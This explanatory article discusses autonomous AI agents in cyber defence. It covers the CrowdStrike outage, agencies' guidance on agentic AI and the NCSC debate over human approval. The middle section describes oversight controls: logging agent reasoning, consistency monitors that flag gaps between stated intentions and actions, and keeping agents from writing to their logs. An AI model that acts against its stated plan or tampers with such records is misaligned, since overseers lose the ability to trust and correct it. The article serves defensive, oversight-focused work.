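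CrowdStrike could easily reverse the update on its own servers, but the computers that had crashed could no longer connect to receive the reversal. Before treating an action as reversible, designers need to test whether the undo command still works after the action has gone wrong.

CrowdStrike then added checks on the number of inputs, began releasing detection rules in stages, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft introduced a way to remotely repair Windows computers that fail to start. It also began working with security companies to move their software out of the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

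If CrowdStrike had released the rule in stages, starting with 1% of the affected computers, and had noticed the fault before the second stage, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when a rule is sound and an attack is already spreading, a staged release leaves the other 99% unprotected during the first stage. A company can shorten that stage for urgent rules, but should not skip it.

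### What official guidance allows

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, including the US cyber security agency CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It covers AI agents in general. Later that month, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published guidance on using AI for cyber defence. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies as co-authors. The table applies the two guides to common actions.

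| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Sorting alerts and summarising evidence | AI, with analysts checking its findings |
| Narrow, reversible responses that people have approved in advance | AI |
| Containment in an uncertain case | AI proposes, a person reviews |
| Restoring a system or rolling back data | A person approves |
| Deleting logs or audit records | A person approves, and the request waits until then |

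Under the guidance on defence, humans should approve "high impact or state-changing actions", but systems may act autonomously if the actions are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Isolating a laptop fits both descriptions, since it changes the machine's state. The sensible reading is that approving a type of action in advance counts as human approval. If an organisation read the first clause strictly, an analyst would have to approve the isolation of each infected laptop individually.

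*Careful adoption* says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It also recommends that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This is a safe fallback for most office work, but during an intrusion the attacker keeps working while the agent waits. Defenders therefore need to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers.

*Careful adoption*, the agencies' guide, recommends monitoring and logging an agent's internal reasoning and decisions as well as its tool use. It also recommends flagging differences between the agent's stated intentions and its actions, which is the job of a consistency monitor, and giving agents no write access to the logs. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that long reasoning chains produce large, repetitive logs in which useful information is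 hard to find.

In separate advice, the NCSC calls for real-time monitoring, the ability to halt agents immediately and a named person responsible for each agent's operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

In another guide, on defending against AI-enabled attacks, the Australian Cyber Security Centre asks company boards to accept that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable because of rapid patching, including the occasional bad patch. In the formula's terms, the board would agree on D before an incident. An analyst who knows the board has accepted a ten-minute outage is less likely to hesitate.

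### The dispute over human approval

The NCSC has argued both for and against letting defensive AI act alone. Its planned Cyber Shield would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses in national networks and "blue" agents to defend them. Computer Weekly reports that the agency envisages these agents working "without necessarily needing human intervention". The argument for this autonomy rests on speed and numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC expects attackers will soon be able to automate an entire intrusion, which would leave defenders fewer chances to respond and could overwhelm them.

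Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, set out the difficulties in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. Attackers can clearly tell when they succeed, and they lose little when they fail. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked, and a mistake disrupts the systems they are trying to protect. Martin reports Chismon's conclusion that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do.

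Chismon's second point is stronger than the first. Software can act safely without knowing whether it has stopped an attack, as long as the action does little harm when it is wrong. The NCSC's own framework allows for this by judging the risk of automating an action on five factors: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one office laptop affects one person for a short time, and staff understand the effect and can undo it. A new firewall rule written by an agent might affect every customer, and nobody may know which services it breaks until they fail.

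Requiring approval also protects less than it seems to when alerts arrive by the hundred. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 646 warnings was formally in control of the order. An analyst with ten seconds for each request will probably approve nearly all of them, and the log will record human approval for decisions that nobody really made.

The case for acting first and reviewing afterwards therefore seems strong for isolating ordinary machines and accounts, if the software caps how many machines it can isolate and staff have tested how to reverse the isolation. The case is much weaker for agents that devise their own response, because nobody can approve in advance an action the agent hasn't devised yet. These agents usually take minutes, which is enough time for them to write out a plan and for an automated monitor to check it. A person may also have time to check it if there are only a few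 incidents. Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use is an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it as part of Cyber Shield.
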